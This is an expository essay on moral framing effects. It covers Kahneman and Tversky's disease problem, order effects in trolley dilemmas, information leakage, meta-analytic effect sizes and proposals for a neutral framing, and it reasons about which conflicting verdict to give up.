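# Which verdict to give up when moral judgments change with the framing

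## What a framing conflict shows and what it leaves undecided

A framing effect occurs when people answer the same question differently depending on how it is presented. For example, patients may respond differently to a treatment when a doctor gives its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the facts are the same. Psychologists have studied such effects since the early 1980s in choices about money and public health and in moral judgment. If someone judges the same act right under one description and wrong under another, they have to give up one of the judgments, but it is often unclear which.

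A *framing* is one way of describing, ordering or asking about a case, where the case itself does not change. A *verdict* is the moral judgment that a person, or a system such as a language model, gives about a case under one framing. A *framing conflict* is a pair of opposite verdicts on one case under two supposedly equivalent framings.

Several rules might settle a framing conflict. One can recheck whether the descriptions match, treat one of them as neutral, accept the verdict that most framings produce, keep only verdicts that hold under every framing, look for the cause of the error, or defer to a moral principle. All of these rules start from the fact that the verdicts conflict, and that fact establishes less than it may seem to.

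### The disease problem

The standard example is the disease problem, which dates from 1981. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 read that under Program A "200 people will be saved", while Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A, the sure option. Another group of 155 read the same story with the programs described by the number of deaths. Under Program C "400 people will die", while Program D carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C.

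A and C are the same option, since saving 200 out of 600 people leaves 400 dead, and B and D are also the same. Kahneman and Tversky explained the change in people's choices by the starting point that each wording suggests. Readers told how many people will be saved are encouraged to start from 600 deaths and count gains, and people tend to take a sure gain. If they are told how many will die, they are encouraged to start from no deaths and count losses, and people tend to gamble to avoid a sure loss.

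The result violates what Kahneman and Tversky called invariance, the principle that people who recognize two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them together should make the same choice when they see them apart. Hardly anyone objects to invariance, including the respondents. Those who had contradicted themselves were typically puzzled when the experimenters pointed out the contradiction. After rereading both problems, they still wanted the sure option in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version, but they also wanted their answers to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to a perceptual illusion, which persists after the viewer has learned that it is one.

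*Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference abstract, reports a main experiment in which 1,313 participants rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and later rated them again. In the first round, 62% of the paired responses were inconsistent. The count apparently includes ratings a single point apart, and the average gap within a pair was only about one point, so the 62% figure makes the inconsistency sound more dramatic than it was. In the second round, participants removed 46% of these inconsistencies entirely and left 30% exactly as they were. They fully resolved 52% when they saw both cases on one screen (joint evaluation) and 38% when they saw the cases one at a time (separate evaluation). Some participants openly recognized that they had been inconsistent but did not change their ratings.

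Many people give up one of their verdicts when they get a second look, and many do not. But the experiment measured agreement between two ratings, so a participant who changed a sound rating to match a mistaken one counted as having resolved the inconsistency, just like a participant who did the reverse.

People also need to notice the conflict, and they spot inconsistency less often in their own moral judgments than in other people's. Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found this in both online experiments in *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, which used samples representative of the British population (814 and 1,623 people).

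### Three claims that cannot all be true

Take a respondent who chooses A in the first version and D in the second, and who means both choices as moral judgments. That person accepts three claims:

1. The sure program is better than the gamble (the verdict under the "saved" framing).
2. The gamble is better than the sure program (the verdict under the "die" framing).
3. The two framings differ in nothing that matters morally (the *equivalence claim*).

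Any two of these claims are consistent, but accepting two means rejecting the third. If the sure program is better and the wording makes no moral difference, then the sure program is better however it is described, so the second claim is false. By the same reasoning, the second and third claims rule out the first. Someone who is certain of both verdicts can keep them, but must then hold that "200 saved" and "400 die" describe situations that differ in some morally relevant way.

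The last option, denying that the framings are equivalent, is more defensible than it looks. Critics of framing research have long argued that supposedly equivalent wordings convey different information. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) call this reply controversial and think people would have to argue for it case by case. They point out that if the framings are equivalent, at least one has produced an incorrect judgment, "even if we do not know which one".

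"At least one" is the right phrase, because both verdicts may be false. The two programs have the same expected toll, 400 deaths, so a person who cares only about the expected number of deaths will think them equally good and reject both the first claim and the second. That person can pick A on one page and D on the next without contradiction. Kahneman and Tversky asked which program people "would favor", and an indifferent respondent can answer that without believing that one program is better. The triad applies only to someone who does believe that one is better.

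Logic shows that the set of judgments is faulty but gives no reason to drop one rather than another. Feeling sure doesn't help much either. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people who are confident in a choice might still choose differently under another framing, and their puzzled respondents seem to have found each verdict compelling while reading the version that prompted it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, reach a similar conclusion about people who contradict themselves from one week to the next. They argue that without an independent way to tell which judgment is correct, nobody can determine which one, "if either", deserves trust.

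### How much error a conflict implies

Inconsistency does put a limit on how often a judge can be right. Suppose that a judge answers a set of yes-or-no cases under two framings, that the framings really are equivalent, and that each case has exactly one right answer. Let *p* be the share of cases on which the judge flips, that is, gives opposite verdicts under the two framings. On a flipped case the judge gives both possible answers, so one is right and the other wrong, which makes an accuracy of one half. On every other case the judge is either right twice or wrong twice. If *s* is the share of these stable cases that the judge gets right, then

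average accuracy = *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*s*

Since *s* can only range from 0 to 1, average accuracy over the two framings is at least *p*/2 and at most 1 − *p*/2.

A judge who flips on 30 cases out of 100 can therefore average 85% at best, but several very different judges would reach that figure. One is right on all 100 cases under the first framing and on 70 under the second. Another has the reverse record, and a third makes 15 mistakes under each framing. All three could flip on the same 30 cases, so nobody could tell them apart by their flips alone.

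The judge could be wrong in all 70 stable cases, which would make average accuracy 15%. For a *consistent chooser*, someone whose answer stays the same under every framing tested, *p* is zero and the formula allows any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

The same arithmetic works for many people judging one case, with *p* as the share of people who flip. In the disease problem each group saw only one version, so we can't observe individual flips, but we can still work out a minimum for *p* from the percentages. Suppose that the two groups were alike and that answering one version would not have affected the answer to the other. The sure program was chosen by 72% in the "saved" version but only 22% in the "die" version, so at most 22% of people would have chosen it both times. At least 50% would therefore have chosen the sure program in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version. The true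 share of people who flip could be as high as 94%, if nobody would have chosen the sure program both times. With groups of this size, the 50% figure also has a margin of error of about ten points either way. If half of the respondents flip, average accuracy can be at most 75%.

That ceiling is generous, because it counts everyone who does not flip as right. If exactly half of the respondents flip, 22% always choose the sure program and 28% always choose the gamble, and those two groups cannot both be right. Assuming that one of the programs really is better, the published percentages give the average directly:

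| If the better program is | Right under "saved" | Right under "die" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sure one | 72% | 22% | 47% |
| the gamble | 28% | 78% | 53% |

Either way, the respondents did about as well as chance, but the two rows differ on which wording caused the errors. In the first row, the "saved" wording leads most people to the right answer and the "die" wording misleads them. The second row reverses these roles. The responses give no reason to prefer one row over the other, and a larger sample would narrow the margins without changing that. With only two framings, the verdicts alone can't show which wording misleads people. With three or more, it becomes possible to estimate how often each framing leads people wrong, given certain assumptions about how the errors are related.

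### How common and how large the effects are

The disease problem is an extreme case, so its figures should not be taken as typical of moral judgment as a whole. The broadest evidence comes from McDonald and colleagues, who pooled 146 experiments from 109 published articles, with 49,564 participants. They studied valence framing, which describes options by either their good outcomes (lives saved) or their bad ones (lives lost). They measured each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

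Most of the experiments had a between-subjects design, in which one group sees the positive framing and another the negative. The pooled effect in these experiments was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). Effects were about as large in students as in other people, and about as large online as in person. Scenarios without a threat to life produced a slightly smaller effect (0.43, against 0.51 where lives were at risk), but the difference was not statistically significant.

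McDonald and colleagues also found clear signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Too few such studies turned up, and suspiciously many studies fell right at the threshold of statistical significance. After the researchers added 93 estimated missing studies, the effect fell to 0.22. On a question that would otherwise split people evenly, an effect of 0.50 corresponds to a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between framings, and 0.22 to roughly 9. By the argument above, at least that share of people must change their verdict with the framing, so average accuracy can be at most about 90% in the first case and a little over 95% in the second. The 50-point gap from 1984 corresponds to a *d* above 1, but the pooled effect was 0.55 even for the unmodified disease problem.

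The pool deserves some caution. McDonald and colleagues set out to exclude studies that asked for a choice or a preference rather than a moral judgment, but 116 of the effects came from the disease problem, which asks which program people would favor. The effect in the other scenarios was still significant, at 0.46, so the result does not depend on that one problem, but many of those scenarios were variations on it.

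A gap between two groups also differs from the share of people who flip. An earlier meta-analysis subtracted one group's percentage from the other's and concluded that about 80% of people's intuitions stay the same when the framing changes. McDonald and colleagues object to that step because different amounts of flipping can produce the same gap. A 20-point gap appears if 20% of people flip in one direction and nobody flips in the other, but also if 50% flip in one direction and 30% in the other. As in the disease problem, the gap is the minimum share of people who flip, and the real share may be far higher.

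To find a framing conflict within one person, researchers have to ask the same people about both framings, which is a within-subjects design. McDonald and colleagues found only 19 articles using this design, with a pooled effect of 0.67. This figure can't be compared with effect sizes from between-subjects studies, because the two designs divide by different standard deviations. It is therefore not evidence that framing matters more within one person than between groups. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argued that between-subjects studies alone could not show how far framing effects extend, and ran a within-subjects study of four types of moral framing effect. They concluded that the case against the reliability of some moral judgments had become stronger. Whether that case also undermines intuition in general is a larger dispute, and the answer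 depends partly on how serious a mistake would be.

The effects of other kinds of framing vary in size. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, varied the wording and order of moral dilemmas and found effects that were not always large and did not always appear. Order can matter when people judge two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one life. The agent flips a switch in one version and pushes a man into the trolley's path in the other. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, point out that in a well-known experiment of this kind, seeing the push first moved ratings of the switch by only half a point on a seven-point scale. By contrast, *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports moral judgments that reverse completely when the experimenter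 asks for them differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even high levels of academic expertise did not appear to reduce framing or order effects in the types of scenario they tested.

Counting flips also misses some of the influence of framing. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) that a framing can change how strongly someone holds an intuition without changing the intuition itself. Someone affected only in this way is a consistent chooser by the definition above, so the accuracy bound does not reflect the change.

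Moral judgments can also flip without any reframing. In their 2022 study, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas about killing one person to save others, then gave them the same six about a week later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other, ranging from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. More than half reversed themselves at least once. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from people who reported having reconsidered after thought or discussion.

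Some of the flips in any within-subjects framing study may therefore be ordinary wavering, and the effect of the framing is whatever exceeds that. The 14% is only a rough guide to how much to subtract, since a person who sees both versions in one sitting can remember the first answer and repeat it. But flips limit accuracy whatever their cause. If each dilemma has one right answer, people who reverse themselves on 14% of them are right at most 93% of the time, averaged over the two weeks, even when the framing stays the same.

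## Checking whether the two framings describe the same case

Before giving up either verdict, a reasoner should check whether the two framings describe the same case. If they don't, both verdicts may stand, and there is no conflict for the other rules to settle. Comparing the stated facts isn't enough, because two descriptions can state the same facts and still lead a reasonable person to picture different situations.

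### What a choice of words gives away

Most framing researchers have treated two descriptions as equivalent when each logically entails the other, as "80% of patients survive" and "20% of patients die" do. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this standard is too weak because a speaker's choice of wording can "leak" information. They call two descriptions *information equivalent* only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker used.

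They tested this with dice, in an experiment also described in Sher and McKenzie's *Framing effects and rationality*. Each participant rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white, and others had five black and one white. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice, so the colors often came up in unexpected proportions. When black came up exactly three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than they would expect from the die.

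A listener can use this to infer the type of die from the wording. Suppose she hasn't seen the die and thinks the two types are equally likely. If she hears "black three times out of six", the probability that the die has only one black side is 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If she hears "white three times out of six", it is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. The two reports entail each other, but they support different conclusions about the die. Whenever speakers use a wording more often in one situation than in another, hearing it makes that situation more likely.

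People do seem to draw such inferences. In another experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full cup and an empty one, asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup, and then asked for either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup". Participants, who did not know what the experiment was about, handed over the cup that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one.

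The same inferences can produce a framing conflict about a moral question. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that people who read that a new treatment has a 50% survival rate are more likely than people who read that it has a 50% mortality rate to infer that the old treatment did worse. Suppose both groups must say whether a doctor ought to move patients to the new treatment, and the first says yes and the second no. Each answer may be right about the situation the group pictured. But the old treatment had only one survival rate, so at most one of those situations is real. In an experiment, the wording is no evidence about which one is real, because the researcher assigns it at random.

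Leakage therefore makes the readers' answers reasonable, but it doesn't make both of them true of the actual case. The remedy is to supply the missing fact, here the survival rate of the old treatment, and ask again. In a 2017 study that McKenzie and colleagues review, Leong and others did something close to this. They described a basketball player as having made 40% of his shots or missed 60%. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so presumably knew what a normal percentage was, showed a much smaller framing effect than other people. On a medical question, the same experts were as susceptible to framing as everyone else.

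A rival explanation, which Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe as the traditional view, is that people prefer "75% lean" beef to "25% fat" beef because "lean" has more positive associations. If so, the wording has swayed people without giving them any information, and their judgments really do conflict. Sher and McKenzie note in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that one can usually see at a glance whether two descriptions are logically equivalent, but one has to study how speakers choose their words to find out whether they are information equivalent.

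### Does leakage explain the disease problem?

This research is incomplete for the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full description of both programs, including the numbers saved and the numbers dead, and asked which they preferred. People then described the programs to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So a speaker's wording of the sure program is some evidence of which program they prefer. But nearly everyone described the gamble using both lives saved and deaths, whatever they preferred, whereas each version of the original experiment used only one of these for both programs. Nobody has shown that describing both programs in terms of lives saved gives a listener any information that favors the sure one. Sher and McKenzie said they did not know whether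 leakage matters here, and in 2025 McKenzie and colleagues still regarded its relevance as not well established.

Other critics have argued that the two versions differ in plain meaning. Mandel proposed in 2014 that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If people read both versions this way, the sure program means 400 deaths or fewer in the "saved" version and 400 or more in the "die" version. The gamble has an expected toll of 400 deaths in both. Someone who wants to minimize deaths should then choose the sure program in the first version and the gamble in the second, as most respondents did.

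McKenzie and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the same pattern appears in gambles over money, where "at least" is not a plausible reading. Kühberger found in 1995 that the effect disappeared when he completed the description of the sure program ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"). That fits Mandel's proposal but does not confirm it. Kahneman and Tversky's account predicts much the same result, because a sentence that mentions both outcomes no longer encourages readers to count only gains or only losses.

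### When one case changes how another looks

In the trolley problem, an order effect creates a framing conflict when the same person would judge flipping the switch differently depending on whether the pushing case came first. Approving of flipping the switch while condemning the push is not a framing conflict, because those are two different cases.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, found the usual asymmetry in versions with three people in danger instead of five. On a scale from 1 (certainly should not act) to 6 (certainly should), the switch averaged 4.40 (moderate approval) when people judged it first and 3.51 (the midpoint) when they judged it after the push. The push averaged about 2.4 in either position.

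They explain the asymmetry by the causal structure of the two cases. In the switch case, turning the train separately causes the rescue of three people and the death of one. If the train broke down just after the turn, all four would live. A reader can attend to either effect, and by default most attend to the rescue. In the pushing case, the rescue happens only through the victim's death, because his body stops the train, so nobody can think through the rescue without thinking of the killing. Seeing the push first directs attention to the killing, and that focus carries over to the switch. A focus on the rescue cannot carry over from the switch to the push, because there the rescue depends on the death.

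To test this account, Wiegmann and Waldmann asked people in one experiment to rate each act from 1 (clearly killing) to 6 (clearly saving). The switch scored 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after the push. They also found the asymmetry in stories about a fire, a shark and poisonous gas, even when the two cases in a pair came from different stories. It persisted when the number of people at risk rose from three to a thousand.

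One could take these results as good news for moral intuition. *Framing Effects*, a set of online lecture notes on moral psychology, suggests that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued by contrasting such cases, might consider her method vindicated. Comparing the cases draws attention to whether someone's death is the means of saving the others or a side effect, and that difference may matter morally.

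That may well be right about the difference between the push and the switch, but it does not support the lower rating of the switch. If the push is wrong because it uses a man's death as a means, that is no reason to lower the rating of the switch, which does not. The direction of the shift also depends on which case people see first. Wiegmann and Waldmann wrote a third case in which three people stand on the track and the agent can push them to safety, after which the train runs on and kills one person further down. People approved of this rescue, and seeing it first raised the switch's rating from 4.28 to 4.69, though the increase was only borderline significant. The switch case itself was the same in these experiments, so changing the order does not change the case being judged, and a judge who rates the switch differently depending on what came before it still has a conflict to resolve.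 A sensible response is to consider the switch in both orders before answering.

### Two legitimate concerns

Two framings may convey the same information and describe the same facts but bring different values to mind. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has argued that some framing effects of this kind are rational. As McKenzie and colleagues summarize his view, a person facing a conflict of values should be able to see the problem from several viewpoints, describe it from each, and compare what they reveal. Their example is Sartre's student, who must choose between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. He may think he should go when he describes leaving as "joining the resistance", and think he should stay when he describes it as "abandoning my mother". Both descriptions are accurate, and each mentions something he has reason to care about.

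But Bermúdez's argument falls well short of justifying all framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues note that it would take a lot of work to show that any particular effect comes from this kind of flexibility, and that Bermúdez himself does not explain the disease problem this way. More basically, the flexibility consists in holding both viewpoints in mind. A student who says "go" on Monday and "stay" on Tuesday because a friend phrased the question differently has not weighed his country against his mother on either day. Once he does weigh them, he has both duties in mind however the question is phrased, so the wording no longer gives him a reason to change his answer.

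He may still find neither option better. McKenzie and colleagues argue that this is common, because people's values often do not rank every pair of options. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price above which he wouldn't buy it. If a person were exactly indifferent between the sure program and the gamble, he would prefer the sure program once it saved 201 people instead of 200, but if his values do not rank the two, one more life may not be enough to decide between them. In that case, if he chooses the sure program under one description and the gamble under the other, neither choice is a mistake.

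As with indifference, this defends the choices but not the belief that one program is better, so a respondent who believed this of each program in turn was wrong both times. A set of choices can also be harmful even when each is harmless alone. McKenzie and colleagues point to an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which the options people preferred in two successive problems combined into a gamble slightly worse than the combination of the options they rejected.

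### Stable intuitions that contradict each other

In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) reports that when he thinks about the disease problem, both verdicts and the equivalence claim seem right to him at once. He suggests that each of these three intuitions can be stable even though they conflict. If so, a framing may not temporarily change how people think in a way that makes them lose sight of one verdict while they give the other.

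Knobe compares this to the problem of moral luck. Most people think that a careless driver who kills a child deserves much more blame than an equally careless driver who gets home safely, that the two drivers differ only in luck, and that luck alone cannot make such a difference. Philosophers who study this problem look for an argument against one of these three claims rather than expecting their intuitions to settle with time, and some reject the claim that luck cannot make such a difference.

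If Knobe is right, asking people again, or on a calmer day, will not remove a framing conflict. His proposal also treats the claim that the two framings are equivalent as an intuition that could be mistaken, just as the two verdicts could be. Knobe offers the proposal as a first step toward a theory and presents no new data. It can't explain every change in judgment, since many people in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study reversed a judgment within a week when only the names had changed. But it fits the respondents who still felt drawn to both answers after they had understood the contradiction.

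### Testing a proposed difference

If the equivalence claim is open to question, somebody has to decide when to reject it. Kahneman and Tversky eventually left this to the people making the choice, who were to consider both problems and decide whether the differences justified different answers. But people who have already given different answers have a reason to say yes. In a version of the disease problem run by McKenzie and colleagues, about 20% of participants changed their choice with the wording. Asked to rate how reasonable it was to do so, on a scale from −3 to 3, these participants gave an average of 1.3, against 0.1 for everyone else. These figures cover only the 53% who passed a fairly hard comprehension question. Hearing arguments for and against consistency hardly changed either group's views.

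Someone determined to find a difference between two framings can always find one, because any two descriptions differ at least in their words. Wiegmann and Waldmann make a similar complaint about theories that explain order effects by the "salience" of one case. Once the results are known, they argue, a theorist can always pick out some feature that makes the required case more salient.

One way to test whether a proposed difference between the two framings is a reason or an excuse is to state it as a general claim and apply it to a new pair of cases, where it counts against the verdict the reasoner would like to give. A reasoner who still accepts the claim is treating it as a reason, while one who drops it was using it only to protect the original verdicts.

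Suppose a person condemns the push but approves of the switch, and explains that the push involves laying hands on someone. In Wiegmann and Waldmann's rescue case, the agent also pushes people, off the track and out of danger, and one person dies as a result. If physical pushing makes an act wrong, this act is wrong too. Yet participants who judged it first gave it an average rating of 4.87 in one experiment and 4.27 in another, well above the midpoint. A person who agrees with them has to give up the explanation. The explanation also doesn't account for judgments about the shark story, where the agent shoots a man on a pier so that he falls into the water and the shark eats him instead of three others. Nobody pushes anyone, but participants condemned the act at least as strongly as the push.

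Now suppose the person's explanation is that the push uses someone's death as a means. This explanation applies to the shooting and, correctly, not to the rescue. To test it where its implication is unwelcome, we can raise the number of people saved to a thousand, which gives a powerful reason to push. With a thousand people at risk, and when each case came first, participants on average rated the switch 4.94 and the push 3.08, a gap of 1.86 points, compared with 2.11 when three people were at risk. The larger number made people more willing to push, but as a group they still judged the push much worse than the switch, even with a thousand lives at stake. These are averages over different people, so they show only that the explanation can pass this test, and each person still has to check whether they accept its implication themselves.

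The same test applies to the disease problem. Suppose someone defends both verdicts by saying that a program that saves people is better than one under which people die. A government he opposes plans to cut emergency services, and 600 people are in danger. Its press office first writes that 400 of them will die, then changes this to say that 200 will be saved. He will not agree that the plan has improved, so he can't use the difference between "saved" and "die" to defend his own verdicts. If he says instead that he read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", he can consistently apply that reading to the government's plan, since a plan that might save more than 200 people is better than one that will save exactly 200.

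A stubborn reasoner can repair the explanation each time it fails. After the rescue case, "pushing is wrong" becomes "pushing someone to his death is wrong". The repair may be a real improvement, but the new explanation needs its own test. After enough repairs, the explanation will apply only to the original two cases and will just restate the two verdicts.

The opposite problem is harder to deal with. A person who believes that foreigners' lives count for less can apply that belief to every new pair, including pairs where it counts against a policy he likes, and pass the test each time. The test can expose explanations that people invent to protect a verdict, but it can't expose a sincere prejudice. Only moral argument can show what is wrong with that.

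## Choosing one framing as the neutral one

If a reasoner finds no difference between two framings that survives this kind of testing, they must give up at least one verdict. A natural way to choose is to look for a form of description that favors neither side. The reasoner translates every version of the case into this single form, the *canonical framing*, judges the case in that form, and drops any earlier verdict that disagrees.

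Translating one framing into another is often easy, and in the disease problem it takes one subtraction. It is much harder to show that the verdict reached after translation deserves more trust than the verdicts it replaces.

### Total assets and expected deaths

Kahneman and Tversky could think of only two ways to guarantee that people give equivalent problems the same answer. One is to convert every version into the same canonical representation. This is why the standard advice to business students is to consider each decision in terms of total assets rather than gains and losses.

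One of their experiments shows how the advice can help. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better at the same odds. When another 86 people saw the two combined options, all of them chose the better one.

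The procedure works here, because anyone who adds up the outcomes has a reason to drop the more popular pair of choices. But that reason rests on the principle that nobody prefers less money at the same odds, and the principle holds however one describes the money. The totals only make it easier to see that it applies.

Kahneman and Tversky still thought the advice was hard to follow. They argued that people naturally think about gains and losses, and can't intuitively add up all the decisions they face at the same time, even in simple problems. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), they contrasted choice with vision. A white circle seen from a sharp angle in dim light still looks white and circular, because the visual system corrects for the angle and the light. People don't automatically correct for framing when they choose between options.

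Choices about lives raise a further problem. The two disease programs save the same number of lives on average, so no shared principle favors either one. A reasoner could restate both versions in terms of lives saved, the wording under which most people chose the sure program, or in terms of deaths, the wording under which most chose the gamble. Either rule would guarantee consistent answers, but most people would have to give up the gamble under the first rule and the sure program under the second.

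Tversky and Kahneman's medical example has the same difficulty. Respondents read about two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and recovery, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. When respondents saw the figures as numbers of survivors, 18% preferred radiation. When they saw them as numbers of deaths, 44% did. The framing affected experienced physicians as much as patients. Tversky and Kahneman noted that preferences would be consistent if people put all the outcomes in one form, such as survival rates. Death rates would make them equally consistent, but the choice between the two forms would move at least a quarter of the respondents from one treatment to the other.

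Kahneman and Tversky asked whether people should evaluate a public health policy like the disease programs by overall mortality, by mortality from all diseases, or by deaths from the one disease, and they gave no answer. The choice can matter even if every figure is accurate. In another of their experiments, people imagined buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total. If the calculator cost $15, 68% would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on it, but if it cost $125, only 29% would. The wording seemed neutral about what to compare the $5 with, yet most people apparently compared it with the price of the calculator rather than the whole purchase. Leaving the baseline out doesn't make a description neutral, because readers supply their own. If people think about lives in a similar way, saving 200 people will seem a large achievement out of 600 but a small one out of everyone who dies in the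 country that year.

The other route is to rank options by their actuarial value, the average result expected over many repetitions. For the disease programs, this is the expected number of survivors. A program that saves *s* of the 600 people on average loses 600 − *s* on average, so the program with more expected survivors always has fewer expected deaths. The ranking is therefore the same under either description, and nobody has to pick a neutral wording.

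The actuarial criterion supports neither verdict in the disease problem, because the gamble saves 600 × 1/3 = 200 people on average, as many as the sure program.

Calling the programs equally good is also a moral position. It implies that a one-third chance of losing nobody exactly makes up for a two-thirds chance of losing everyone. Some people will disagree, perhaps under both wordings, because they think a government should not risk losing everyone when it could certainly save some. The actuarial criterion removes the influence of wording by counting only the expected total, but this also excludes attitudes to risk that don't depend on wording.

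Kahneman and Tversky thought the criterion had some appeal for human lives but was clearly inadequate for money. A large majority of people prefer a certain $800 to an 85% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $850 on average. Economists have accepted since Bernoulli's 1738 essay that this preference can be reasonable. Kahneman and Tversky added that the criterion cannot apply to outcomes that lack an objective unit.

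Even deaths can be counted in more than one way. In the lung cancer example, more patients are alive after one year with radiation (77 of 100, against 68 with surgery), but more are alive after five years with surgery (34, against 22). A third measure is the total number of years that 100 patients live during the five years. If deaths fall evenly between the reported dates, that total is about 287 years for radiation and 283 for surgery, nearly a tie. All three are actuarial criteria, and choosing among them requires deciding how much an early death matters compared with a later one.

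Adding up health outcomes also commits people to trade-offs that many of them reject. Luptáková (2025), in *Inconsistency in moral judgements*, gave a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom dilemmas about which of two groups of patients to treat. Commonly used principles for setting health priorities allow enough very minor burdens to outweigh one very large burden. Most respondents who prioritized the more severely ill when the groups were equal in size rejected that trade-off. The public could be wrong, but using a sum of burdens as the neutral standard takes a side in the dispute.

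### Showing both descriptions

A less ambitious proposal is to state both how many people would be saved and how many would die, instead of choosing one. This removes the one-sidedness of the original versions, and the framing effect disappeared when Kühberger described the sure program this way.

Stating both the rescues and the deaths does not guarantee that readers give them equal weight. Kahneman and Tversky argued that losses affect people more strongly than gains of the same size, and most of the undergraduates they asked refused to stake $10 on a coin toss unless they stood to win at least $30. If readers respond to deaths as they do to losses, the fuller wording may still push them toward avoiding deaths. Deciding whether that push is a bias or a correct view of how bad deaths are requires a moral judgment. The wording also has to put one outcome first, and the order may have its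 own effect.

A related proposal is joint evaluation, which shows people both versions together and helps them become consistent. In *Fallible but improvable*, participants fully resolved 52% of their inconsistencies in joint evaluation, against 38% in separate evaluation. A third group, who also saw their own first ratings on the joint screen and had to say whether those ratings were consistent, fully resolved 51%. This prompt seemed to shrink the remaining gaps a little, but the difference from plain joint evaluation was not statistically significant.

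Neither the abstract nor its two tables report which verdict people dropped. Someone who first rated the two cases 5 and 2 could end with 5 and 5, 2 and 2, or 3 and 3, and all three would count as fully resolved. In the third, the person would have abandoned both original ratings.

Kahneman and Tversky did find an asymmetry between framings in a different experiment. Of people asked to imagine arriving at a theater and finding they had lost their $10 ticket, 46% said they would buy another. Of those asked to imagine losing a $10 bill instead, 88% said they would still buy a ticket. When the same people answered both questions, seeing the lost-cash version first made them more willing to replace a lost ticket, but seeing the lost-ticket version first did not make them less willing to buy a ticket after losing cash. Kahneman and Tversky inferred that people could see the sense in treating a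 lost ticket as lost cash, but not the reverse.

That may be a sign of which framing people trust on reflection. But the order effect in the trolley problem also goes mostly one way, and that does not make the lower rating of the switch any more likely to be right. People may keep a verdict after comparing the framings because it is well founded, or only because they feel it strongly. Kahneman and Tversky also conceded that the ticket problems may differ in substance, because paying twice for the same seat may be more annoying than losing $10.

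Joint evaluation can also lead people to treat different cases alike. Barak Corren et al. (2016) studied two dilemmas that people usually judge differently. Researchers often explain the difference by whether the agent intends the harm or only causes it as a side effect. Participants who considered the dilemmas together gave up this distinction. Some accepted the harmful act in both cases because it saved more lives, and others rejected it in both because they objected to the act itself. If the distinction is morally important, joint evaluation led them into error. It also led them to opposite verdicts, so a judge who trusted joint evaluation would still have to choose between two consistent answers.

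*Moral preference reversals* reports an even sharper change, across six studies with 719 participants. People who rated the acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. People who compared the acts side by side ranked them the other way round. This is probably because "many" and "a few" are easy to compare with each other but hard to evaluate alone. If so, comparing the acts side by side would make the numbers clearer, but it could also make them seem more important than they are.

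### Judging without knowing who one is

The philosopher John Rawls suggested that fair principles for a society are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in that society. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) applied the idea to particular dilemmas. Participants first reasoned about a dilemma without knowing which of the people affected they would be, and then judged the ordinary version. In the pushing case, for example, someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people involved has a five-in-six chance of surviving if the agent pushes and a one-in-six chance if he doesn't.

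In seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, Huang and colleagues found that people who had reasoned in this way made more choices that favored the greater good. The effect appeared in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars, and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. It depended on impartial thinking, and did not come from participants sticking to their first answer, thinking about probabilities, or taking other people's perspectives in general.

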